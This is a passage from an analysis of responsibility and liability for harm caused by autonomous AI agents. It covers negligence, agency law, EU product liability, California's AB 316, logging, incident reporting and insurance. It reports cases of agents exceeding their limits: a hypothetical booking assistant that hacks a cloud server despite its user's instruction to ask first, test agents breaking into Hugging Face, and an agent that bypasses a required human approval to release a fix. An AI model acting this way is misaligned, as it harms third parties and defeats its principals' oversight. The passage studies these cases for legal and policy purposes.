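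*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. One can defend such a view by disputing different steps of Matthias's argument.

Delegating a task is itself an act. A hospital may not control what its agent does on a given day, but it decides whether to use the agent, for what, and within which limits. One can therefore accept both of Matthias's premises and still deny that his conclusion settles the matter, because people can be responsible for the decision to delegate even if they are not responsible for the machine's later behaviour. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings. But he calls this a different point and adds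 that there may be no safe alternative to such lifts.

If there isn't, and the lifts save everyone time, then installing one was reasonable and nobody is to blame for the missed meeting. This need not be a problem. Matthias himself describes an engineer who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and he accepts that nobody is responsible for the loss. People who act reasonably have always had accidents, and some accidents with agents will be like that.

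If blame attaches to the decision to delegate, as the reply holds, then two hospitals that install the same diagnostic program with the same care deserve equal blame, even if the program kills a patient at only one of them. Yet most people would probably blame the hospital where the patient died. The same puzzle arises with two equally careless drivers, only one of whom hits a child. Philosophers call this moral luck, and it complicates blame in general, not only blame over machines.

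Another reply is to dispute the first premise. Matthias requires people to know the particular facts surrounding their action, but in ordinary life it is often enough to foresee the kind of harm. The owner of a dog that bites does not need to know whom it will bite next. Similarly, Uber's engineers only needed to know that people cross roads and that the software might misjudge them, not to foresee that it would mistake Herzberg for a vehicle.

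Matthias objects that statistics are no guarantee. A manufacturer who knows that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly does not know which lift will fail, but can still prepare for the other 3%, for example by making sure that stranded passengers can call for help.

It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the kind of harm that must be foreseeable. If "something may go wrong" is enough, every harm is foreseeable and the condition excuses nobody, but almost no harm is foreseeable if the description has to include every step. The Hugging Face attack falls in between, because few people would have predicted an attack by hundreds of cooperating test agents, but after the warnings in May and June, OpenAI could hardly claim to be surprised that its agents broke the limits of a test. Real gaps in responsibility are therefore most likely the first time a kind of harm occurs, and they narrow as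 people learn about it.

People can also agree in advance who will answer for an agent, as a ship's captain answers for the ship even while asleep. Even if Matthias is right about blame, someone can then be responsible without being to blame. This is also the most useful reply to the problem of many hands, because a company can name one person to look after each safeguard and another to check that enough safeguards remain.

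Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would give final responsibility to the agent's owner. He reasons that whoever receives something decides whether to accept it. The agent's software does not have to act on what the language model suggests, and the owner does not have to use the agent. In the email case, the owner would be responsible for the damage. The rule has the advantage of being simple, but Burgess accepts that complicated cases may require a compromise between several parties, and that negligence could shift the balance.

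But the safety driver in Tempe also had her responsibility assigned in advance. Uber's design relied on her to take over in an emergency, and its software warned her 0.2 seconds before the impact. Such an assignment is fair only if the person has the time, information and power to carry it out. A company that deploys an agent can give someone that power, but a person who installs one on her laptop may have no practical way to inspect the model or test how it responds to strangers. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. For the laptop owner, developers would at least have to provide a record of who gave the agent its orders and a way to stop it before it does something drastic.

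## Who is liable under current and proposed law

Someone has to bear the loss an agent causes, even if no one is to blame. If a court rejects the victim's claim, the victim bears it. Whether a claim succeeds depends on the country, the type of loss and what the victim can prove, and an agent's autonomy makes the proof harder.

### The class that opened at midnight

IMDA's working group applied the law to a hypothetical case. Alice's personal assistant is an LLM agent that can use a web browser as she would. She keeps her phone number and card details in a document hosted by a cloud company, and has given the agent a link to it. With each new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it buys anything or opens sensitive data that she has not already authorised.

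One day she tells it to sign her up for a popular class as soon as booking opens at midnight. At that time the cloud company's service is down for maintenance and the agent cannot open the document, so it hacks into the servers. Its written reasoning shows that it considered this a high-impact action and would normally have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up. The break-in lengthens the outage and costs the cloud company money. It also exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers then lose money to identity thieves.

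The cloud company and these strangers want compensation. They could claim against Alice, against the firm that sells the assistant, or against the developer of the model inside it. The seller is the deployer because it decides what the assistant can do. In its terms, the seller warns that the assistant may act unexpectedly and makes users responsible for whatever it does. Another firm supplied the tool that clicks and types in the browser, but that tool worked as designed.

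IMDA published the example in May 2026. It looked much less far-fetched two months later, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Negligence

Negligence is the usual claim when one party's carelessness harms another. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her loss, and that a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of loss.

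The duty of care is doubtful because the developer and the deployer have had no dealings with the victims. IMDA's group agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably cause damage. But Singapore's courts also require a close enough relationship between claimant and defendant, and a duty to everyone a firm's agent might affect would extend to the whole world. In favour of a duty, these firms aim to sell to huge numbers of people, and the public already expects them to repair security flaws. Another obstacle is that English courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, which is all that the victims of identity theft have suffered.

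To decide whether anyone was careless, the group looked at what each party controlled. It suggested judging someone like Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She seems to meet it, since she had repeated her safeguard with every task. She could have stayed up to watch the agent, but that would have defeated the purpose of having it book the class for her.

The deployer could have tested whether the assistant tended to ignore instructions or break the law when it met an obstacle. The deployer could also have built in an approval step that the assistant could not skip, so that Alice did not have to rely on a request in her prompt. The developer could have trained the model to refuse illegal acts and told the deployer about known weaknesses. But it is hard to say how much testing is enough for an assistant that can attempt almost anything, and the standard may rise quickly.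 A legal commentary on Mondaq warns that running an agent with little oversight may look reasonable now but negligent once better practices are common.

English law would probably treat the parties in a similar way. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises a statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts. The Taskforce expects careless users to be liable for foreseeable harm and developers of task-specific applications often to owe a duty of care. It considers developers of general-purpose models less likely to be liable when the harm comes from a use that they could not foresee or that others tested badly. Professionals may also be negligent if they fail to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

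Proving the cause may be the most expensive part of the claim. The break-in could have resulted from the model's training, the deployer's set-up, Alice's wording or a combination, and the victims have none of the records. The agent's written reasoning, if accurate, suggests that it understood Alice's instruction and disregarded it, so better wording might not have prevented the break-in. Some members of IMDA's group thought a claimant might find it nearly impossible to identify what went wrong inside a trained model. Others replied that courts often deal with difficult evidence and can divide damages between several careless parties.

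A claimant normally has to show only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the way it came about, so foreseeability is less of a problem than it first seems. The group gave the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have expected theft, but it knew that a trading agent could lose people money.

The same argument is weaker for a booking assistant. Its seller might expect it to book the wrong class or pay twice, but breaking into a server and exposing strangers' documents is arguably a different kind of harm. Some members thought that unexpected behaviour is now foreseeable because everybody knows agents behave unexpectedly, but that would make the test meaningless unless the claimant also named a type of harm. A better argument is that this type of harm is becoming familiar. One member described an agent that had fixed a bug but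 needed approval from a head of engineering who was off work in another time zone, so it bypassed the approval and released the fix. After incidents like that and the attack on Hugging Face, a deployer will find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen an agent circumventing an obstacle.

On these facts, the victims' most promising negligence claim is against the deployer, which knew more about the assistant's use than the developer and had more control over it than Alice. That claim could still fail. IMDA's group accepted that the agent might have broken in even if everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care. In that case the cloud company and the strangers would bear their own losses.

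### Agency law

When a human agent acts for someone else (the principal), a claimant may not need to prove that the principal was careless, because agency law can treat the agent's act as the principal's own. Mondaq's commentary describes three ways this can happen under US law. The principal may have given actual authority, through instructions or by repeatedly allowing similar acts. She may have led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority, which is called apparent authority. Or she may ratify the act afterwards by knowingly accepting its benefits.

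None of these fits the break-in well. Alice told the agent to ask before doing anything drastic, so she did not authorise the break-in, and the cloud company never believed that she had. If the agent got her a place in the class and she kept it after learning how, the cloud company could try to argue ratification, but keeping the place is quite different from approving the hack.

A more basic difficulty is that the US definition requires an agent to consent to act for the principal, and software is not a legal person that can consent. For the same reason, the UK Taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system the way an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs at work. If Alice had been an employee and had used the assistant carelessly at work, her employer could still be liable for her carelessness.

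Ideas from agency law are more useful when an agent makes a deal. If Alice lets her assistant buy things for months without objecting, a shop has a good argument that she authorised the next purchase too.

Deals that nobody would have wanted are harder to judge. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Quoine, the operator of a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange, had failed to update some security credentials, which cut the exchange off from outside market prices. A trading firm's program then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine argued that the trades were void because of a mistake that the other side knew about.

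The court had to decide what a program's owner "knew" about trades made without human involvement. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program. He had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognised an obvious error.

The majority's test works for a program that always follows the same rules. An LLM agent may make a choice its programmer never considered, and then there is no relevant state of mind to find. The dissenting judge's test avoids this problem, but IMDA's group worried that businesses could not rely on a deal if a court might later find it commercially unreasonable.

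### The Air Canada chatbot

The best-known ruling on an AI system's mistakes did not rely on agency law. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for a trip to his grandmother's funeral. According to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the chatbot told him he could pay the full price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy required him to apply before the flight.

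Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have followed a link in the chatbot's answer to the correct policy. It also argued that it was not liable for what its agents, employees or representatives told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. News reports said the airline had called the chatbot "a separate legal entity", but that phrase seems to be the tribunal's own summary of the airline's vaguer argument, because the passage of the ruling quoted by Lerners, a Canadian law firm, begins "In effect, Air Canada suggests".

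The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, carelessly gave him false information, and caused him a loss when he relied on it. He won $650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the two fares, according to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*. Tribunal fees and other amounts brought the total to $812.02.

Sookman (2024) describes the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt was also an easy claimant to compensate, because he was the airline's customer and had relied on information on its website. The cloud company in the class-booking case was not the deployer's customer and did not rely on anything the assistant said. The ruling would help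 the company answer a deployer that blamed the assistant as a separate party, but the company would still have to prove that the deployer owed it a duty of care and had been careless.

### Workday and rejected job applicants

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is using agency law to try to hold Workday liable for software it sells to help employers screen job applicants. He sued the company in a federal court in California, alleging that its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs and discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was neither his employer nor an employment agency.

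US discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 the court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because employers had delegated to it some of the work of choosing and rejecting applicants. Under this theory the agent is the company, so the court did not have to treat the software as a legal person. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim.

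Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. Mobley's surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes one group whatever its purpose, so he does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. The software's autonomy is therefore less of an obstacle than it would be if he had to prove intent. He does need evidence of how the tools treated large numbers of applicants, and Workday and its customers hold most of it.

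According to the Mondaq commentary, the case is a sign that an AI vendor can be directly liable alongside the companies that use its product. That could matter a great deal to job applicants, who may have been rejected by a hundred employers using the same software. It would do little for the cloud company, because the theory depends on discrimination statutes that mention agents and on employers delegating a task that the law already regulates.

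### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has turned the principle behind the Air Canada ruling into a statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not use the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

In a Californian court, neither the deployer nor the developer in the class-booking case could defend themselves by arguing that the assistant had decided on its own to hack the server. Alice could not either, because she used the assistant.

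All of them would keep their other defences. Business groups feared that the law might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, even evidence of what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable or who else was at fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, says that plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case and that defendants may present relevant evidence against it. So Alice can argue that she took reasonable care, and the deployer can argue that its testing was adequate or that most of the fault lay in how the developer trained the system.

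The banned argument may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. The deployer cannot use "the agent acted on its own" as a defence, but the fact that the agent ignored a clear instruction is also evidence that the deployer could not have foreseen the break-in. A judge will have to decide how much of that evidence to allow and what the jury may conclude from it.

The statute probably changes the outcome of few cases for now. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defence, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that it would not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. The statute's main effect is to stop defendants from developing the argument in future cases.

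### The EU's strict liability for defective products

One form of strict liability comes from the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. Under that case's rule, a landowner who brings something dangerous onto his land is liable if it escapes, however careful he was. Some members of IMDA's group thought an agent exceeding its instructions was rather like the escaping water, while others hesitated to call software a dangerous thing.

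Product liability is a more natural fit. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects and counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The rules cover products first placed on the EU market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 replaced the original wording, "after 9 December".

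The victims of the class-booking agent would recover very little under the directive, because it compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table shows how it would apply to the losses in IMDA's example and to two others that the same break-in might have caused.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's lost income and repair costs | No | Only natural persons can claim |
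| Exposure of strangers' private documents | No | A privacy infringement does not create liability by itself |
| Money that strangers lose to identity thieves | Probably not | It is financial loss without injury, damaged property or destroyed data |
| Psychological harm that a doctor recognises | Yes | It counts as personal injury |
| A stranger's family photographs, if the agent deleted them | Yes | The directive covers the destruction of data not used professionally |

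People whose data leaked can still claim compensation under data protection law, which the directive doesn't change. They would have to show that somebody broke that law, and in IMDA's example the cloud company had taken its industry's standard security measures.

Under the directive, the owner of the deleted photographs could claim against the deployer, as manufacturer of the assistant, without proving that it was careless. She could also claim against the developer if the deployer had built the developer's model into the assistant and the model was defective. If both were liable, she could collect the full amount from either and leave them to divide it. If a manufacturer were outside the EU, she could claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. She could not use the directive against Alice, who neither made nor supplied the assistant.

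She would have to prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, how it works with other products, and whether it can keep learning after release. Most people would expect a booking assistant not to break into servers, so a defect is easier to prove than what careful testing would have looked like.

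The directive also lets the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in a form the claimant can understand, once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible. The order must be proportionate and take account of trade secrets.

In several situations the court then presumes what she would otherwise have to prove:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
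- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

The photograph owner could argue that hacking a server to book a class is an obvious malfunction. If that failed, she could rely on the model's complexity. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that a fault in the cloud company's own software deleted the photographs.

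A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. A developer might try this defence when a model behaved in a way nobody expected, though the defence gets weaker as testers document more agents exceeding their limits. A manufacturer is also normally not liable for a defect that arose after the product went on sale, unless the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls or from a missing safety update. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, so weak security at the cloud company would not reduce its liability.

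Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. This could protect the makers of a program like OpenClaw, which ran the agents in the *Agents of Chaos* study, if they supply it that way. A company that builds such a program into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

Victims normally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. With less than four months left before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, while twelve countries had draft laws and the other twelve had none, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The national laws will also differ. For instance, Finland plans to keep excluding the defence of undiscoverable defects, and both Finland and Sweden have drafted wording that could make it easier to trigger the presumption for complex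 products. A court may have to decide whether the directive permits that wording.

### Proposals that are not yet law

Another EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have suited the class-booking case better. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover fault-based claims, including those brought by companies. In some cases it would have let a court presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. That could have helped the cloud company, because proving this link is one of its main difficulties, but the company would still have had to prove the fault itself. The Commission has withdrawn the proposal, as SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes. There has been a move to revive it, but it has no legal force.

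In Britain, the strict liability rules in the Consumer Protection Act 1987 usually apply to AI only when it is part of a physical product. They cover a robot vacuum cleaner that starts a fire, but generally not a booking assistant on a website. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on changing this.

The Law Commission provisionally proposes, on its *Product liability* page, that "product" should include software and AI systems, however they are supplied, and design features of social media and other online platforms. Victims could claim for destroyed or corrupted data, and a court could presume a defect when evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. The government would then have to decide whether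 to legislate, so British victims will have to rely mainly on negligence for some time.

The UK Taskforce thinks existing law can deal with most AI harms. It may be right that judges have the legal concepts they need, but a victim also needs evidence and money for experts. A negligence claim against an AI developer would hardly be worth starting over a loss of a few hundred pounds.

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people harmed by them bring product liability claims in federal court.

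IMDA's group considered strict liability for agents in general, which would cover the losses that the EU directive leaves out. Victims could claim from any of a defined set of parties, such as the developer and the deployer, or from one party that had to pay first and then recover the money from the others. They would not have to work out whose software was at fault to be compensated.

Opponents replied that strict liability has traditionally applied to dangerous activities or to products with a clear purpose, whereas a general-purpose agent can do harm almost anywhere. They argued that a firm facing unlimited claims might stay out of the market. They also feared that companies would stop testing their agents thoroughly if the law treated them the same as companies that did not.

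The second objection is weaker than the first. Strict liability still gives a company a reason to test, as long as it can afford the damages. The group's possible compromises deal better with the open-ended risk. A law could limit strict liability to high-risk uses, cap the amount, or cover only victims close to the original act. The cloud company might be one step away from that act and the victims of identity theft two, so a "one-hop" rule would compensate the company but not the individuals.

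### Criminal law

Criminal courts mainly punish wrongs rather than compensate victims. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and for most serious offences this includes a guilty state of mind. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend to access a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised.

In the class-booking case, nobody fits that description. Alice was asleep and had told the agent to ask first. The deployer's staff did not know the break-in was happening, and the developer's staff had never heard of the server. A court cannot convict the agent, because it is software, even though its written reasoning looks very much like a decision to break in.

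If Alice had instead told the agent to get the document even if it had to hack the server, she would have been using the agent as a tool for her own crime. An instruction to get her into the class "whatever it takes" falls somewhere in between. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated most when they could set a general goal without mentioning a lie. An equally vague instruction to an agent could leave a prosecutor with little evidence of what the user knew.

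The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) covers private, public and criminal law. It raises concern about cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does, as quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. The paper describes possible gaps but does not propose a new offence.

One way to fill such a gap is to punish a person's own failure to take precautions. After Elaine Herzberg's death, for example, prosecutors charged the safety driver over her own conduct and did not have to prove that anyone meant the car to hit a pedestrian. Italy's Decree 160/2026 applies a similar idea to the people who build and run AI systems, by making it an offence to deliberately leave out required safeguards. Prosecutors do not have to explain why the system acted as it did, but they must prove that the omission was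 deliberate and that it endangered life or safety, which a leaked card number would not normally do.

### What the contracts say about responsibility

The UK Taskforce expects contracts to remain the main way of dividing AI risks between businesses in a supply chain. According to the Mondaq commentary, AI vendors can use contracts to disclaim liability, limit damages and make the business customer responsible for complying with the law. Vendors may also require the customer to keep a human involved in the agent's decisions. If the customer then lets the agent run overnight without supervision, the vendor can argue that the customer broke the contract.

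Suppose a travel agency buys the booking assistant for its staff, the assistant breaks into the cloud company's servers, and a court orders the agency to pay £200,000 for negligence. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, which are £6,000, the agency must bear at least £194,000 itself, even if most of the fault lay in the vendor's software. A large bank might persuade the vendor to accept a higher limit or to indemnify it (promise to cover its losses), but a small agency will probably have to accept the standard terms.

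A contract normally binds only the parties who made it. The deployer's terms make Alice responsible for the assistant's actions, but the cloud company and the strangers never agreed to them and can still sue the deployer. IMDA's group noted that a clear disclaimer might affect whether the deployer owed a duty of care, or how far that duty went. If the deployer paid the victims, it could also use the terms to try to recover the money from Alice. In Singapore she might challenge the term under the Unfair Contract Terms Act, which restricts some disclaimers.

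Alice has a contract with the cloud company too, since it stores her document. If its terms make customers responsible for any software they connect to their accounts, the company could sue her for breach of contract without proving that she was careless. That would reverse the result in negligence, because the person with the least control over the agent would be the easiest to sue.

A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person under the Product Liability Directive, so the owner of the deleted photographs could claim despite any such limit in the assistant's terms of use. But this protection does little for business customers. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) points out that software sold purely between businesses falls largely outside the directive, because companies cannot claim and the directive does not cover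 property used only for work.

After the break-in, the travel agency might therefore have to compensate the cloud company in negligence, but it would have no claim of its own under the directive and could recover only £6,000 from the vendor under its contract. In California, AB 316 would also stop it from arguing that the assistant had acted autonomously. Before buying the assistant, the agency would do well to negotiate a higher limit, or at least to insist on access to the assistant's records, because without them it could not show that the vendor was at fault.

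## Tracing an agent's acts and paying for the harm

A liability rule compensates a victim only if she can find out who was behind the agent and that party can pay. To identify the party she needs records, most of which other people hold, and her compensation depends on money that somebody set aside before the accident.

### From a break-in back to a person

Suppose the cloud company whose servers Alice's assistant hacked wants to know who did it. Its own logs show when the requests arrived, which documents they opened and which internet address they came from. They may not show that the intruder was software. From there, the search could go like this:

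1. The address belongs to a firm that rents out computing. That firm checks which customer was using the address at the time and names the deployer, perhaps only after a court orders it to.
2. The deployer searches its activity logs for the session that sent those requests. The log shows the user's account, her instructions and each step the assistant took.
3. The account leads to Alice, and the instructions show that she told the assistant to ask first.
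4. The log also names the model, which leads to the developer. The developer's test results and reports of earlier incidents may show whether it knew that the model tended to get round obstacles.

Each step depends on someone having kept a record. If the hosting firm, the deployer and the developer each have an independent 80% chance of still having theirs, all three records will be available only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The cloud company could sue the deployer after the first step, but it would struggle to prove carelessness without the log.

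### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) examines three measures that would make this search easier. It presents them as options for further study and does not call for immediate adoption.

An agent identifier is a label that the deployer attaches to an agent's requests. It might reveal only that some agent sent the request, or it might point to a particular agent and an "agent card" listing its user, deployer, permissions, test results and earlier incidents. A website could block agents that did not meet its security standards. But a plain label is easy to leave off, so its absence does not prove that a human sent the request. A label that is hard to forge needs a cryptographic signature. An agent that can break into a server might also be able to bypass the software that adds the label.

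Another is real-time monitoring, in which software checks an agent's actions as they happen. It could pause a large payment until the user confirms it, as banks do when they suspect fraud. It could also compare several agents and flag prices that move together, although rivals' prices also move together when their costs rise. Monitoring does not require a stored record, which is good for privacy but leaves an investigator with nothing to read afterwards. It also catches only what the software can recognise immediately.

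Activity logs record what went into an agent and what it did. They are the most useful evidence of responsibility, because they connect an act to a user's instruction. Some harm takes months to appear, so the logs would have to last at least as long, but many business customers want them deleted sooner. When Chan and colleagues wrote, Google's "no-logging" option for such customers kept logs for 72 hours. If the cloud company took four days to notice the break-in, those logs would be gone.

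| Record | What it can prove | Who holds it | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's own log | What happened to the victim's system, and when | The victim | Small, because the victim already has the data |
| Agent identifier | Which agent sent a request, if the label is genuine | The deployer, and the website or bank that received the request | Websites could link a person's activities |
| Activity log | What the user asked for and what the agent did | The deployer, with parts held by the providers of the agent's tools | Can include private messages and files |
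| Incident report | What a firm found out, and when | The firm and whoever it informs | Transcripts can expose users and other victims |

The loss of privacy could be large. If Alice's assistant books her classes, answers her email and talks to her doctor's receptionist, a full log of its work would record much of her life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use such records for surveillance. They suggest releasing only totals when totals are enough, and identifiable records only when an investigator shows a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. The cloud company would then get the log of one night's session and none of Alice's other bookings. In financial regulation, the CFTC already makes a similar distinction by collecting identifying information on traders above a certain size.

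When someone downloads a model and runs it on her own computer, no deployer keeps a log. Firms that rent out computing could look for very large deployments, but they would miss an agent running on a laptop. The only records of that agent's acts would be those held by the websites and tools it used.

### Whose name is in the log

Investigators can blame the wrong party even when an agent's log is complete. Many people give an agent their own password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online logins, warns that the agent's actions then look identical to the person's in every log. An investigator cannot tell whether the person or the agent opened a file. An innocent user could therefore be blamed for something the agent did, and a dishonest user could claim that the agent was responsible.

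The usual remedy is to give the agent its own credentials and link them to the person it works for, so that the log shows Alice's assistant acting with Alice's permission. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that companies can do much of this for their own agents with existing standards. It is harder with consumers' agents, because a shop or bank has little control over how those agents identify themselves.

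Asking a human to approve each step also leaves a record, but people who are asked too often stop reading the requests, a problem NIST calls consent fatigue. The log would then show that Alice approved the act but would be little evidence that she understood it.

### What has changed since the 2024 proposal

Singapore launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the country's digital ministry, summarises the recommendations for organisations that deploy agents. Organisations should limit an agent's powers before it starts work, decide which steps need human approval, test the agent and restrict it to approved services, and inform and train its users. Under the framework, humans are ultimately accountable. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic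 AI* notes that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The approval steps could help trace an agent's acts, since each would show who had allowed what.

NIST began its own programme the following month. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an organisation could tie each act to an agent and then to the human who authorised it, using logs that nobody can secretly alter. This first draft left out agents from untrusted outside sources, the ones a victim most needs to identify.

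The draft drew more than 600 responses, and in October NIST published ten design principles that also cover consumers' agents. Under the principles, as summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and leave a record it cannot change. NIST admits that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles, and it has yet to publish its practical guide. So by late 2026 an official design for tracing agents existed, but the cloud company could not count on an intruder having a traceable identity.

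Companies also publish little about the agents they sell. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found that 25 disclosed no internal safety test results and 23 had no published information on testing by outsiders. To show that a deployer ignored a known weakness, a victim will therefore often have to get the evidence through a court, which EU law now makes easier.

### Incident reports

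A firm whose agent misbehaves usually learns more about the cause than the victim can. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026, sets out voluntary practices for such cases. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits, even if no outsider is harmed. By that definition, OpenAI probably had a control incident in late May 2026, when its agents reached the internet without permission, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

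The word "uninstructed" excludes some cases that look the same to a victim. If a malicious web page had tricked Alice's assistant into hacking the server, the cloud company would lose just as much, but the agencies would treat the hack as instructed, and so not primarily as a control incident. It would still count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, but the distinction affects which failures firms study and report as failures of their agents.

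Under the practices described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, firms should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs, including records of actions that their safeguards blocked. Humans should verify the main facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Firms should then notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if it only used those systems to reach others, and share timelines and transcripts with them. Firms should also make any reports the law requires, and can voluntarily tell the government about near-misses.

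None of this gives a victim a right to demand the records. Ariel Parnes, the co-founder of a security firm, argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. He points to long delays before some victims heard what had happened and says victims should keep their own logs as independent evidence. His firm works in this field, so he has an interest in the advice, but it is sensible because a victim with no log has to accept the account of the party it may want to sue.

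Lawyers may make that account less complete. National Law Review advises firms to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate, so that they can keep the findings confidential in court. It also expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a firm acted reasonably, which would help victims. The practices focus on training and testing, although they may apply to deployers. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incidents and may also revise its guidance on logs.

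### Insurance

Even if the victim finds the deployer, the deployer may not have enough assets to pay the damages. Insurance deals with this by having many firms pay a small sum each year to cover the harm that a few of them cause.

Suppose a firm uses an agent that has a 1% chance a year of causing £200,000 of harm. The expected harm is £2,000 a year, and an insurer might charge £2,500 to cover that and its own costs. If the firm has only £20,000 in assets, it has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because without it the firm can lose at most £20,000, or £200 a year on average. Many countries require drivers to have insurance partly for this reason. If the law required it for agents too, victims would get their £200,000, and the firm would have to take the full risk into account.

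Insurers can also reward care with lower premiums. Suppose an approval step that the agent cannot skip costs £500 a year and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.4%. It reduces the expected harm by £1,200, so a firm whose insurer passes on the saving will install it. But the insurer must be able to check that the step exists and is still switched on, so it will want logs and audits. National Law Review expects the new US definitions of incidents to appear in insurers' questionnaires. If an insurer cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, it has to charge them all the same premium. A firm rich enough to pay for its own accidents might then take less care with insurance than without it.

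Some insurers are excluding harm done by agents from ordinary business policies, which firms may assume already cover it. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. A law that made insurance compulsory would have to restrict such exclusions. Otherwise, a firm could comply and still have no cover for the harm its agents did.

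### Why the largest losses are hard to insure

Insurers can cover the 1,000 firms in the example if the firms' agents fail independently. They should expect about ten claims a year, costing £2 million in total, and more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years. Premiums totalling £2.5 million a year, with a moderate reserve, would be enough.

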